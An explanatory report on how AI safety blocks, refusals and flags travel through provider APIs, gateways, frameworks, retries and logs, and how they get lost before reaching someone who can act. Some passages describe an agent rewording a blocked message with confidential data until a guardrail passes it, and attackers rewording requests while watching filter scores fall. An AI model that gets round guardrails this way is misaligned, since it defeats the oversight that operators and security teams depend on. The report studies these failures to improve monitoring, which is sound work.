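# Whether AI safety blocks and warnings reach someone who can act on them

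## What a safety intervention signal is and who could act on it

Chatbots, coding assistants and other AI systems have safeguards that can decline a request, cut off an answer, stop an action or flag an account for review. Each time a safeguard does one of these things, it also produces a safety intervention signal, which is information that something appeared to break a rule. The signal may be a sentence on a screen, a field in a software response, a line in a log or a case in a reviewer's queue. The safeguard handles the immediate event. The signal could also warn that someone is planning an attack or that software is doing something it shouldn't, provided it reaches a person who can act on it.

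Suppose an employee asks a coding assistant built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for help that would amount to breaking into a network. While Claude writes its answer, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) checks the text and stops the answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of instructions for programmers, shows that the response in such a case contains a fragment of text, a stop reason of "refusal", the category "cyber", and a sentence explaining that the request could enable cyber harm.

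The assistant's software receives the refusal, and the employee sees only what the assistant's programmers chose to show. The response is marked as a success, so a technician who watches only error rates won't notice the refusal. Anthropic also recommends that programmers automatically retry a refused request on another Claude model, to spare the user the refusal. If the second model answers, the employee has no reason to suspect that the first one refused. The employer's security team finds out only if someone has built a way to report refusals to them.

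When a safeguard stops a request, probably nobody needs to hear about it in many cases. But a block can leave its cause in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that change themselves through use, describes a guard that correctly blocks a response while the stored memory that led to it stays available for next time. A user can also return after losing an account. The alleged shooter in the February 2026 attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had lost a ChatGPT account months earlier and opened another, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

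### Refusals, blocks, flags and faults

A guardrail is any component that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions against a rule and can stop or change them. Microsoft, whose Foundry service lets companies build on AI models, builds its guardrails from controls. Each control specifies a risk to look for, where to look for it, and whether to "annotate" or "annotate and block" when it is found. This is roughly the general difference between a flag and a block. A flag marks content or an account as possibly breaking a rule but doesn't stop anything by itself. A block stops a request, a response or an action, and comes from a component outside the model.

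A refusal comes from the model itself. Developers train models to turn down certain requests, and the model does so in ordinary prose, such as "I can't help with that". Companies don't always use the terms this way. Anthropic uses the stop reason "refusal" when a classifier has intervened, which is a block under these definitions. When Claude itself declines, its reply is a standard text response.

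A safety intervention differs from a technical fault, such as a server timeout or a garbled request, which can be fixed by repairing something or trying again. An intervention happens when the system is working as designed, and trying again usually fails. Anthropic, for example, warns that re-sending a refused request to the same model tends to bring another refusal. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a defence system for AI agents, adds that guardrails often fail in ways unrelated to server health. For example, a guardrail can respond quickly but misjudge every input. The system therefore records the decision for every interaction, along with the agent involved, the boundary it tested, the policy version, the delay and the outcome.

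A signal also does not prove that anyone did anything wrong. *Persona Guardrail* points out that block rates alone cannot reveal how often a guardrail errs, because measuring that requires examples whose right answer is already known. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test for Aegis, a filter on agents' actions. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly caught six of 500 harmless actions (1.2%). At the same rate, an organisation whose agents take 100,000 harmless actions a day would get 1,200 false alarms, and someone would have to tell them from the real ones.

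### Where intervention happens

Intervention can happen in the model, in a classifier around it, in a policy check on an agent's actions, or at the level of the user's account. Where it happens largely determines what form the signal takes and who gets it first.

A model's refusal goes to the user as text, while a classifier's decision goes first to the software that called the model. Microsoft's classifiers can scan what the user sends and what the model returns. For agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as e-mail or a database, Microsoft is previewing scans at two more points: the call an agent proposes to make to a tool, and the content the tool sends back. An agent's own guardrail completely replaces the underlying model's, so if a company sets a violence control only on the agent's input and output, nothing scans its tool calls for violence. A log that shows no detections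 may therefore mean only that the content was not scanned.

For tool calls, the first recipient of a safety signal may be the agent. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guardrail that examines each proposed call together with the agent's plan, then passes it, blocks it or returns corrective feedback. The agent revises its plan and tries again, up to a set limit. If the retries run out, the guardrail blocks the call for good and alerts a human, who receives the full history. This is sensible for a missing customer number, which doesn't warrant alerting a human. It looks worse when an agent tries to send confidential data, is blocked, and rewords the message until it passes. Nian and colleagues describe a record in which an auditor sees a sent e-mail but no trace of the blocked one before it, and so cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or got around it. Aegis has a "pending"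 verdict for doubtful cases, which holds the action until a human reviewer decides.

Account-level checks cover a user's activity over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a message may seem harmless on its own but be part of a concerning pattern within or across conversations. The company, which makes ChatGPT, automatically scans content and behaviour, and trained staff assess the conversations and accounts that the system flags.

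### Who could receive the signal

The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, defines two roles that are also useful well beyond Europe. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for more than purely personal use. In the opening example, Anthropic is the provider of the model and the employer is the deployer. If another firm built the assistant on Claude, that firm is a downstream provider under the Act. An employer that builds its own assistant may be both provider and deployer.

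Six kinds of recipient matter most, and their views differ a great deal.

The end user sees a refusal or whatever message the application displays, and can rephrase, give up or appeal against a ban. The user is often the person whose conduct is the problem, but is sometimes the victim. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* describes attacks that feed an AI model invisible instructions, usually without the user's knowledge. A plain warning could help in such cases.

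The application developer can see the raw response, including the reason for the stop, and can fix a prompt, change the code, or pass the signal on to someone else. Developers may well treat the signal as a matter of product quality. Anthropic itself advises them to monitor how often refusals occur to find problems with their prompts.

The deployer's security and compliance teams may monitor use through separate tools. In Microsoft's products, Defender for Cloud detects attempts to defeat the safeguards, while Purview lets compliance staff view and audit prompts and responses. Purview can apply its data security policies to a user's interactions only if the application supplies a token that identifies the user. These teams can find out what an employee was working on, suspend access or tighten a guardrail, which an outside company would struggle to do.

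The provider's safety team can compare activity across an account's history. Within privacy limits, OpenAI's reviewers see the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns over time. They can dismiss or escalate the case, and the company can ban the account and the same person's other accounts, and try to stop that person from opening new ones. But when people use a model through another firm's product, the account the provider can close usually belongs to that firm.

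Police see what a company sends them or what they obtain by legal process. They can identify a person, visit them at home and arrest them, which a software company cannot do. OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. In rare cases when a teenager is in acute distress, it may also notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's, without sharing the conversation.

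A regulator mostly sees what the law makes companies report or hand over, and can require changes that affect every user of a product. The AI Act gives this role to national market surveillance authorities. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers events that lead to harm such as death or serious damage to property, so a request that a guardrail stopped may never reach a regulator.

No single recipient has all the relevant information. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, concludes that responsibility for managing the risks of AI agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. A signal can therefore reach one of them but miss the one who could have acted on it.

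### Five conditions for reaching someone able to act

A signal reaches someone able to act when all of the following hold:

1. It is distinct: people or software can tell it from other events, such as a timeout or an ordinary answer.
2. It survives transmission: the software between the safeguard and the recipient passes its meaning on.
3. It is in storage, and stays there at least until somebody has dealt with it.
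4. It arrives in time for the recipient to affect what happens next.
5. The recipient has the context to judge it and the authority to do something about it.

A signal fails if it misses any one of the five conditions, because meeting the others cannot make up for it. Perfect storage does not restore a reason that a program removed earlier, and a timely alert is useless to someone who has no power to respond. Losses also accumulate, even when each condition is usually met. If, hypothetically, 90% of signals met each condition, counting only those that had met the previous ones, about 59% would meet all five (0.9⁵).

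Disaster planners reason in the same way. The United Nations definition of an early warning system for hazards such as floods and storms (UNDRR, *Early warning system*) lists four components: knowledge of the risk, detection, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond. A failure in one component could make the whole system fail.

Nian and colleagues also list five conditions that must all be met, but theirs are for auditing an agent after the event. An auditor must be able to establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The two lists differ in how they treat time. Nian and colleagues count delay as a measure of an audit's quality, so a system can be slow and still auditable, but a warning has to arrive in time for someone to act on it.

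*MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on guardrails for agents that operate phones, defines an intervention window for each unsafe event. The window runs from the earliest step at which there are grounds to intervene, t_e, to the step at which the action would cross the safety boundary, t_c. The guardrail should let the agent continue before t_e, may allow or block from t_e until t_c, and must block at t_c. A person also needs time to read and respond, so a warning is in time only if its delivery time plus the person's reaction time is no later than t_c. If the guardrail has already blocked the action, the relevant window is the one for the next attempt.

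The requirement that a signal be stored is the most open to challenge, because someone could act on a warning that a colleague shouts across the room even if nobody records it. An unrecorded warning works for a single urgent event when the right person is present, but it fails when nobody responds at once or when the danger shows only in a pattern, as with the account-level flags that OpenAI's staff review.

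There is some legal basis for requiring context and authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of "high-risk" AI systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Providing context can also conflict with privacy. *Persona Guardrail* keeps raw prompts out of its routine metrics, which protects users but prevents anyone reading those metrics from seeing what a user asked.

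### Five short cases

Suppose a model refuses to help with a break-in and nobody records the refusal. The signal reaches the user who made the request. For everyone else, it fails on storage, and probably on distinctness too, since the refusal is ordinary text. Even a company that kept every conversation would need a way to pick out the refusals.

When an application replaces a safety block's message with "something went wrong", the user can't tell that a block occurred, even though the classifier's original signal was distinct. The signal may still reach the developer if their software saved the original reason first. The five conditions therefore apply separately to each recipient.

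If a guardrail blocks an action and writes a full entry in a log that no one opens, the warning reaches nobody. The entry might still help an investigator a year later.

A reviewer who reads and understands a flag still lacks authority if they have no permission to suspend the account or pass the case on. A reviewer who can only escalate is a relay, and the signal must then reach someone who can act. Authority can also depend on the kind of danger. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described a small team that could ban users who were planning to harm others and might refer imminent threats to police. At that time, the company did not refer self-harm cases to police, citing privacy.

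Finally, a company may send police a report that lacks the facts they need, such as who the person is or what the person wrote. Even if the report arrives quickly, the officer cannot judge it. The company may not have some of these facts either. OpenAI notes that a user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. An incomplete report can still be useful, however. In a Florida case, OpenAI alerted the FBI to a man's plan to murder his ex-girlfriend, and an arrest followed, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026). The Daily Wire reported that the sheriff's office received logs of the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies, but the deputy who read them still found a pattern of rehearsal and planning.

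## How software turns a block into a generic error

A block starts with a specific reason, for example that an answer scored high for dangerous content. That information passes through several layers of software, often written by different teams, before it reaches a person. The first is the provider's API, the interface through which other programs call the model. Many companies put a gateway in front of the API to translate responses from different providers into a common format, so that one application can use models from all of them. The application often relies on a framework, a library of ready-made code for building chatbots and agents. Any of these layers can replace the specific safety reason with a generic error, an empty result or an apparent success. Most of the documented cases look like ordinary bugs or reasonable defaults, not attempts to hide anything.

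### What providers send

Web services attach a three-digit HTTP status code to every response. A code of 200 means the request succeeded, and 400 means something was wrong with the request. Many monitoring tools count these codes, so the code a provider chooses for a block strongly affects who notices it.

On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, the HTTP status code depends on whether the filter blocks the prompt or the model's answer. According to Microsoft, a blocked prompt produces a 400 error with the code "content_filter". If the filter blocks the answer, the application receives a 200, the code for success. The main sign of the block is then the finish reason, the field that records why generation stopped, which contains "content_filter" instead of the usual "stop". A dashboard of errors will therefore include blocked prompts but miss blocked answers. For some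 purposes the blocked answers seem more important to count, since the model had already produced text that the filter classified as harmful.

An application can also ask for several answers at once, and the filter may block one and pass the rest. Microsoft's sample response for this case contains a normal first answer and a blocked second one, with a status of 200. Code that reads only the first answer will miss the block.

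Azure's handling of filter failures is more worrying, because requests go through unfiltered when the filter is down or too slow. The response has a status of 200, an ordinary finish reason and the generated text, plus an error object that marks the contents as unfiltered. Microsoft advises developers to check for this object. An application that doesn't check can't distinguish filtered answers from unfiltered ones.

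When a filter blocks a prompt, Google's Gemini models return a field called blockReason instead of an answer. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists three values for this field. One is for prohibited content, which usually means child sexual abuse material. Another, "OTHER", covers all remaining reasons. Google's description of it mentions unsupported languages, so some of these blocks may have nothing to do with safety. The third is "BLOCKED_REASON_UNSPECIFIED". With this value, the reason is missing before the response leaves Google, so software that receives the response cannot recover it.

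Gemini provides much more detail when a configurable filter blocks an answer. In Google's example, the finish reason is "SAFETY", and the response contains ratings for four kinds of harm. Dangerous content has a probability score of 0.95 and a severity score of 0.43, and is marked as the cause of the block. The answer's text is missing, so a program that prints only the text prints "None". Since Gemini 2.5 Flash, these filters have been off by default, and the "off" setting returns no ratings, so a log without safety ratings may just reflect the default settings.

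Besides the classifier and plain-text refusals described earlier, Anthropic returns a 400 error when a request fails input or copyright checks. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* shows that programmers also get this error for mistakes such as leaving out the result of a tool call, so the code is ambiguous.

The classifier's refusals are the most informative of the three because they normally name a policy area. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five: cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for everything else. These don't all call for the same response. For example, a programmer can trigger the reasoning category by asking Claude to fill in a field named "reasoning", which doesn't need the security team's attention. The category can also be null, which Anthropic describes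 as a normal, permanent value, so software shouldn't wait for a reason to arrive later.

In Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", which normally means that Claude finished its answer. In other refused turns, the object that holds the details may be null. Anthropic therefore tells developers to check both fields.

Account-level interventions can look like errors too. OpenAI may temporarily revoke an organisation's access to certain models when suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold. The organisation's requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". The code is specific, but an application that handles every error the same way will present suspected misuse as an outage.

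### Many reasons, one code

Gateways have to translate different providers' responses into one vocabulary, and many use OpenAI's, which has a single finish reason for filtered content. Bifrost, an open-source gateway, maps seven of Gemini's finish reasons to "content_filter", according to its documentation. These include prohibited content, sensitive personal information, an unsupported language, and recitation, meaning the model was repeating existing text. A response stopped for possible child abuse material therefore gets the same finish reason as one stopped for reciting song lyrics.

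The common format is a deliberate trade-off. It lets a company switch providers without rewriting its application, and it gives enough information to an application that only needs to know whether to show an answer, but not to someone deciding which blocks to investigate.

Bifrost also had a fault that removed even the shared code. In April 2026 a contributor, astralhpi, reported in *fix(gemini): propagate safety filtering info for Vertex AI and Gemini responses* that the gateway dropped Gemini's safety information during translation. Applications received the finish reason "stop", as if the model had finished normally. When Gemini blocked a prompt, it returned no answers, and Bifrost treated the empty response as a malformed function call. Bifrost's maintainers had not merged the proposed fix by 10 April.

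CodeRabbit, an automated code reviewer, warned that the fix would still miss a blocked prompt if Gemini returned an empty reason. It also warned that the fix stopped treating a denied permission or an exhausted quota as an error. If CodeRabbit was right, the fix would have made the software treat those failures as completed answers.

A gateway can avoid most of the loss by keeping the original value next to the translated one, which doesn't look difficult. In June 2026, htimur (2026) proposed adding a log field to agentgateway, another open-source gateway, to hold Gemini's finish reason before translation. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, takes a different approach that doesn't look difficult either. It has separate values for filtered content, guardrail interventions, and refusals by a streaming classifier.

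A gateway can't pass on details missing from the response it receives. *Content filters hitting with no explanation despite being set to annotate only* (LaBossiere, April 2026) describes a block on Azure for questions like "What does this company do?" The response gave "content_filter" as the reason, but the field that should have identified the filter was null. A volunteer on Microsoft's forum suggested that a built-in layer, separate from the filters customers can configure, had blocked the answer. Microsoft did not confirm this in the thread. If the volunteer was right, the developer could not tell from the response whether the block was a mistake.

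### Lost exceptions and empty answers

When something goes wrong, a program can raise an exception, an object that describes the problem and passes up through the program's layers until one of them catches it. A good exception for a safety block has its own name and includes what the filter found. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for AI applications, shows how long it can take to get this right.

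orsharab (2023) reported in *Partial content filtering response in Python SDK* that the error for a blocked prompt was missing the inner part that gives the reason. The framework was using a general exception for AI failures, which hid the details. A developer on the project wrote a new exception, ContentFilterAIException, which was merged on 4 January 2024, about three weeks after the report.

Similar problems then appeared elsewhere in the framework. In November 2024, rsaundersbdo (2024) reported in *C# Content filtering annotations missing* that the inner exception, which should have contained the reason for a block, was null. The next month, afrancoc2000 (2024) reported in *Content Filter Exception not happening on Function Invoke* that running a prompt through a Semantic Kernel function produced a general "KernelInvokeException" instead of the new Python exception their code was written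 to catch. A maintainer asked whether the filter was configured properly and what message the exception contained, so it's unclear whether the framework had lost the specific exception or wrapped it inside the general one. In both cases, code that catches the specific exception by name never runs. Neither report records a fix.

Another Semantic Kernel user, aeras3637, reported in late 2024 that a filtered response sent an agent into an infinite loop. The user expected the agent to stop normally. To anyone monitoring the system, this kind of safety block looks like a hung program.

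A blocked answer may not raise an exception. In *Should Content property ever come back null with FinishReason=ChatFilter*, pamims received a response from Azure through Semantic Kernel with no content, a finish reason indicating the filter, and no exception. The raw data seemed to show that none of the filters had fired. People who replied attributed this to Azure's filter, which treats a blocked answer as a successful request, and mentioned a separate function that retrieves the filter's findings. So the details may well be available, but only to a developer who knows to call that function.

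Pydantic AI, a framework for Python programs, handles the empty case better. According to Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error*, the framework raises an error by default when a filtered response is empty. But if the provider sends partial text or a sentence such as "I cannot help with that", the framework treats it as ordinary output and raises no error. An agent might then use half an answer in its next step. Developers can switch on an option that raises an error for every filtered response and keeps the partial text for inspection.

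The application's own code is the last place where the reason for a block can be lost. A Microsoft tutorial on content filtering catches every exception and prints its message. This is fine for a demonstration, but a developer who copied the pattern into a product would treat a safety block and a broken network connection alike. In *Handling safety checks*, on Google's developer forum, Suraj_Sanwal posted code that logs the same warning for two different events: "Response is empty or blocked by safety filters." Anyone who later searches the log for blocks can't identify them from the warning alone.

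Even a provider that documents its refusals carefully can publish sample code that fails to report one. Anthropic's page on stop reasons includes a short function that joins the parts of a long answer. It requests text, continues if the answer hit the length limit, and otherwise returns the text it has collected. If a classifier refuses the first request before any output, the function returns an empty string instead of reporting the refusal. On the same page, Anthropic does advise developers to always check the stop reason.

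An exchange on OpenAI's forum from July 2023, *Prompt through GPT3.5 Turbo returns "undefined"*, describes a case in which users saw the word "undefined", which the programming language JavaScript uses for a missing value. After some discussion, the developer found that the finish reason was "content_filter". The team decided to ask for the filter to be turned off and, in the meantime, to regenerate any blocked answer automatically. That may have been right if the blocks were false alarms, but the exchange contains no sign that anyone checked whether they were.

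Monitoring services can have the same problem as applications. Helicone records companies' calls to AI models, and a post on its forum, *We noticed this issue happening a couple of time*, compares a recorded response with the one its author expected. The recorded response rates the prompt as safe in all four harm categories and counts 120 tokens of output, but the author expected a 400 error from Azure's filter. This is weaker evidence than the Bifrost report because the comparison doesn't establish which component produced the odd record.

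### Signals lost in a stream

Chatbots usually display an answer as the model writes it. The provider sends the answer as a stream of small messages, most of which contain a few characters of text. The safety signal often arrives in a message with no text, so a program that collects only text will discard it.

In Anthropic's streams, the stop reason is null at the start and arrives in one type of message near the end. If a developer's code doesn't read that message, the application receives only some text, or none, before the stream closes.

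By default, Azure holds back each chunk of text until the filter has checked it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* also describes an optional asynchronous mode, which sends text immediately and filters it afterwards. In this mode, Azure guarantees the filter's result only within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words) of the offending text, so the user may already have read it. Microsoft tells developers who use this mode to remove such text from the screen once the result arrives.

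Microsoft's example of a blocked stream is a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The model begins to recite them, then the stream closes. The last message has the finish reason "content_filter" and lists protected text as the cause, but it contains no lyrics. If an application discards messages without text, its user sees the lyrics break off, and its log contains a short answer with no record of the block.

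In Microsoft's example of a harmless stream, one of the filter's reports arrives after the message with the finish reason "stop". A program that stops reading at that message, as is natural, would miss the report. In this example, it would miss only the confirmation that the text was safe.

Streaming also limits how an application can pass a block on to the user's browser. Suraj_Sanwal tried to raise an HTTP error when Gemini's filter stopped an answer partway, but it didn't work. An HTTP response starts with its status code, so the browser has usually received a 200 by the time the filter acts. The developer has to put the warning in the stream itself and write browser code to recognise it.

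### Retries and fallback models

In the cases so far, the signal disappeared but somebody still received a poor result, such as a blank reply. Automatic fallback, which Anthropic recommends, retries the request on another Claude model, so the poor result disappears too. The developer enables it with one setting, and a retried response has the second model's stop reason, typically "end_turn".

There is a good case for falling back to another model. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless cybersecurity and biology work can trigger its classifiers, and a user with a legitimate question is better off with an answer. Safeguards still apply after the fallback. Anthropic sets them according to each model's capability, so a weaker model may be able to safely answer a question that a stronger one could not. The refusal stands in categories that have no recommended fallback.

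When a fallback chain is configured, though, a stop reason of "refusal" means that every model in the chain refused, according to Anthropic's billing guide. A company that counts only final refusals will miss requests that one model refused and another answered.

Developers who inspect Anthropic's API response can see which model answered, a marker in the content where one model took over from the other, and a usage entry for each attempt. According to Anthropic's documentation, the marker also has a field for the category of the original refusal. But *Fallbacks*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to this feature in its testing software, Inspect, states that the API does not report the category when a fallback succeeds. One of the two may be out of date, so a developer who needs the category would need to check a real response.

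Some of these traces are missing in longer conversations. After a fallback, Anthropic's system stores which model answered for about an hour and normally sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model. The responses to those requests contain no handover marker, because no model refused the requests. Suppose a user asks ten questions about breaking into a network, and the first one triggers a refusal and a fallback. The records may show one refusal and nine ordinary answers, although the first model might have refused all ten questions. The usage list still identifies the later answers as coming from a fallback model, so a developer who checks it can count them.

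Anthropic recommends logging each refusal and each answer from a fallback model, and raising an alert when the two counts diverge. This is a sensible way to find users who were left without an answer. It's less suited to finding misuse, because a refusal followed by a successful fallback leaves the gap between the counts unchanged. A safety team would want to look at all refusals, including those a fallback resolved.

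Customers may also encounter fallback in Claude's own apps, where they can opt into automatic switching between models or edit a blocked message and retry it.

Inspect labels a Claude refusal "content_filter" but keeps the category and explanation in a separate field, so the translation does little harm. By default, however, Inspect still scores a test in which the model refuses, typically as zero. AISI warns that this zero is indistinguishable from a real failure at the task. In a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, refusals would make the model look less capable than it is.

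Testers can tell Inspect to raise an error on a refusal instead. AISI cautions that the error may still not reach them. Some tests run inside a scaffold, the code that turns a model into an agent, and a scaffold that catches errors broadly will suppress this one too. One of Inspect's built-in agents also retries three times by default after a refusal, so it reports an error only after four refusals in a row.

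### One blocked request from provider to screen

In this hypothetical example, a company has built an assistant with Pydantic AI that uses Gemini through the Bifrost gateway. The company has switched on Gemini's filter for dangerous content, and its own code catches every exception and shows the same apology. An employee asks a question, and the filter blocks the answer, returning the ratings from Google's example. The provider and gateway behave as described in the documentation and the bug report above. The table assumes that the application uses only the gateway's standard fields.

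| Stage | If the gateway translates the reason | If the gateway drops the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's response | Finish reason "SAFETY"; dangerous content, probability 0.95, severity 0.43; no text | The same |
| Gateway | Finish reason "content_filter"; no text | Finish reason "stop"; no text |
| Framework | A content filter error | A completed response with no text |
| Application log | "Model call failed" | A successful request |
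| Employee's screen | "Something went wrong" | A blank reply |

In the middle column, the gateway drops the kind of harm and the scores, and the application drops the fact that a safety filter acted. The second loss is easy to repair because the framework has raised a specific error, which the company's programmers only need to catch separately and record. Recovering the kind of harm would require changing the gateway, for example by adding a log field for the original reason.

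The cases in the right-hand column are harder to fix because the framework has no filter signal. A separate check for empty answers might catch the problem, but it would report it as a malfunction. If the security team later searched the application's log for blocked requests, it would find none and might conclude that nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

A block can still leave evidence in the token counts. Google's example response lists 38 input tokens and no output tokens, so the company could search for successful requests that produced no output. This search would miss some cases, since pamims received an empty reply with a positive count of output tokens. It would also miss any block followed by a fallback, because the request would have produced a normal answer.

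### How common the problem is

Bug reports show that software sometimes fails to report a block as a block, but they don't show how often. People report the faults they notice, and a block that looks like a success is hard to notice, so most cases may go unreported. But the reports come from public forums and open-source projects, and a fault in one version of a gateway may affect few companies or none. The 2023 Semantic Kernel report also shows that developers sometimes fix these problems quickly.

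Research on older software gives some reason to expect that software will mishandle a block. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems, which spread data or computation across many machines. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had explicitly signalled a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly. About a third of the catastrophic failures involved trivial mistakes, such as an error handler that was empty or only wrote to a log.

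AI applications are similar in one way, since turning a caught exception into a vague warning is the same kind of mistake. But Yuan and colleagues started from failures that had done visible damage, so they could not estimate how often programmers mishandle errors in general. Turning a safety signal into a generic error usually breaks nothing that users would report, so if anything, I would expect these mistakes to last longer.

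It would not be hard to measure directly how much of a block's signal survives each layer of software. Microsoft already suggests that developers confirm their safeguards are active by sending a prompt that should trigger the filter and printing the finish reason. A researcher could run this test on many finished applications, with the owners' permission, and record what remains of the signal at each layer. Companies could run the same check on their own products whenever they update a gateway or a framework.

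### The case for vague messages

Some developers hide the reason for a block on purpose, and they have decent arguments, mainly that detail helps people get around the filter. If an application displayed Gemini's probability scores, an attacker could reword a request, watch the score fall, and keep going until the answer came through. A plain refusal reveals much less with each attempt. Anthropic charges for refusals in some categories, even when they arrive before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

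Privacy is another reason for caution. A message that mentions self-harm could embarrass or endanger someone who shares a screen. Error details may also contain more than the developer expects. The proposed Bifrost fix forwards the provider's explanation word for word, which astralhpi listed as a security consideration, and Pydantic's optional error contains the entire filtered response. An application that displayed either one or copied it into a widely shared log could expose sensitive text.

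Vague messages are also simply easier to read. Few users would know what to do with "HARM_CATEGORY_DANGEROUS_CONTENT".

But vague errors hurt people who have done nothing wrong. In *Azure OpenAI Model Upgrades*, Microsoft employee ShwetaI (November 2025) described moving an application to a newer model and finding that it started to return 400 errors. The message mentioned Azure's content management policy, but ShwetaI still called it "cryptic". If the message had been only "something went wrong", finding the cause would probably have taken longer.

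Naming the general policy area also may not help attackers much. Anthropic supplies an explanation with most refusals and tells developers to display it, so the company apparently considers that much detail acceptable. An application can still withhold scores and exact thresholds.

The message a user sees can differ from the record the operator keeps. Anthropic advises developers to write friendly messages for users and to track refusals separately. An application could display "A safety check stopped this request" with a reference number, while the operator stores the category, the scores and the model involved under the same number. OpenAI makes a similar link by asking people who think a block is a mistake to send the exact safety message, the time and the request ID.

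This arrangement addresses the readability problem and most of the worry about probing. It only partly addresses the privacy problem, because the company now holds a sensitive record and has to restrict who can open it. It can't help when the provider sends no reason or the gateway has already discarded the reason.

Separating the two audiences doesn't settle whether to tell the user that a safety check was involved. Presenting the block as a fault is hard to defend. An attacker can send a harmless request straight afterwards, see that it works, and conclude that a filter stopped the first one. Honest users and support staff are the most likely to believe there was a fault, so the users will keep retrying and the staff will look for an outage.

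## Logs, traces and audit records of guardrail decisions

An operator who wants to keep the full reason for a block must decide where to store it. Companies already collect records about their software, mostly to find faults and keep it fast, and guardrail decisions tend to end up among them. How useful those records are later depends largely on their type and contents.

### Four kinds of record

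A log is a list of time-stamped entries about individual events. For example, an entry might record that an output filter blocked an answer at 14:02:07. Logs are easy to write and search, but unless the entries share an identifier, nobody can tell which ones belong to the same request.

A metric is a number tracked over time, such as blocks per hour. It can show that blocks have tripled since Monday, but not whose requests caused the rise. A company can compute a metric from its log entries, but can't reverse the calculation to recover them.

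A trace records one request's path through a system, and each step on the path is called a span. Someone reading a trace can see what led to an event and what followed it. For example, if a guardrail blocks an answer and the software retries on another model, the trace can contain both steps in order.

An audit record is meant to let an outsider later reconstruct a decision, check whether it followed the rules in force at the time, and judge whether the evidence is trustworthy. An ordinary log entry can serve as an audit record if it has enough detail and some protection against editing. But programmers usually write log entries for other programmers, who rarely need to prove anything to an outsider.

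### What a record of a decision needs

A useful guardrail record needs roughly these fields:

| Field | Example | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:07 UTC | Match the decision to other events |
| Verdict | Blocked | Tell blocks from flags and approvals |
| Rule and version | Dangerous content, version 12 | Check the decision against the rule in force that day |
| Score and threshold | 0.95 against a limit of 0.80 | Tell a clear case from a borderline one |
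| Stage | Model's answer | See whether the model had already produced the text |
| User or agent | Pseudonym 7f3a | Connect events from the same account |
| What happened next | Another model answered | Find out whether the block ended the matter |

A filter's version and threshold are easy to leave out of the log. Suppose a company lowers a filter's threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, and blocks rise the next day. Without those two fields, it looks as if users have started making more harmful requests.

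ai-tool-guard's *Decision Records*, the documentation for a library that checks agents' tool calls, sets out a real record with 12 fields. They include the verdict, the rules that matched, a risk level, a readable reason and a unique identifier for finding the same decision in other systems. There is no field for the policy version or a numerical score, though a developer could put a version number among the free-form attributes.

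One of the 12 fields marks dry runs, in which the library produces a verdict without enforcing it. A log that mixed these verdicts with real blocks would overstate what a guardrail had stopped. *Persona Guardrail* describes such a "shadow mode", in which Uber's guardrail monitors real traffic without blocking anything.

The last row of the table is the hardest to fill. The library provides its record at the moment of decision, before the tool runs, so a log entry written then can't include the outcome or the names of any sensitive fields that the library's output filters remove afterwards. To record these, a developer would need to write another entry later with the same identifier.

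Developers can also choose what happens when logging fails. By default, ai-tool-guard waits for the developer's logging code to finish and passes any error in that code up to the application. This makes a lost record hard to miss, but a slow log delays every tool call, so the documentation also shows a version that doesn't wait. If the write fails in that version, the program prints an error and the agent continues. That seems fine for debugging, but it's a poor choice for records that somebody may later rely on as evidence.

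Another example in the library collects records in memory and sends them to an audit service every five seconds. The code removes each batch from memory before sending it, so a failed delivery would lose the whole batch unless the developer added a retry.

### OpenTelemetry and the proposed guardrail span

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats and tools for collecting logs, metrics and traces. Its semantic conventions standardize field names, so one company's monitoring software can read records from another company's product.

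OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each call to a model that generates a response or requests a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* recommends fields including the response's identifier, the model that answered, the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer, and the server's address. There is also a field for the finish reason.

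These fields are useful for working out what a model costs and which model answered, but much less useful for investigating a block. The finish reason may be the only sign that a block occurred, and a gateway may already have replaced it with a vaguer one.

Pull request 3233, a December 2025 proposal to change the conventions, would fill this gap with a span called "apply_guardrail" and an event for each finding. Microsoft's own distribution of OpenTelemetry already includes a very similar span, which shows how the design works in practice. Each guardrail check gets its own span, nested under the span of the operation it protects. The span records what the guardrail examined (such as the model's input), the guardrail's name, the decision, the agent's identity and, optionally, the user and a reason. It records the content itself only if developers opt in.

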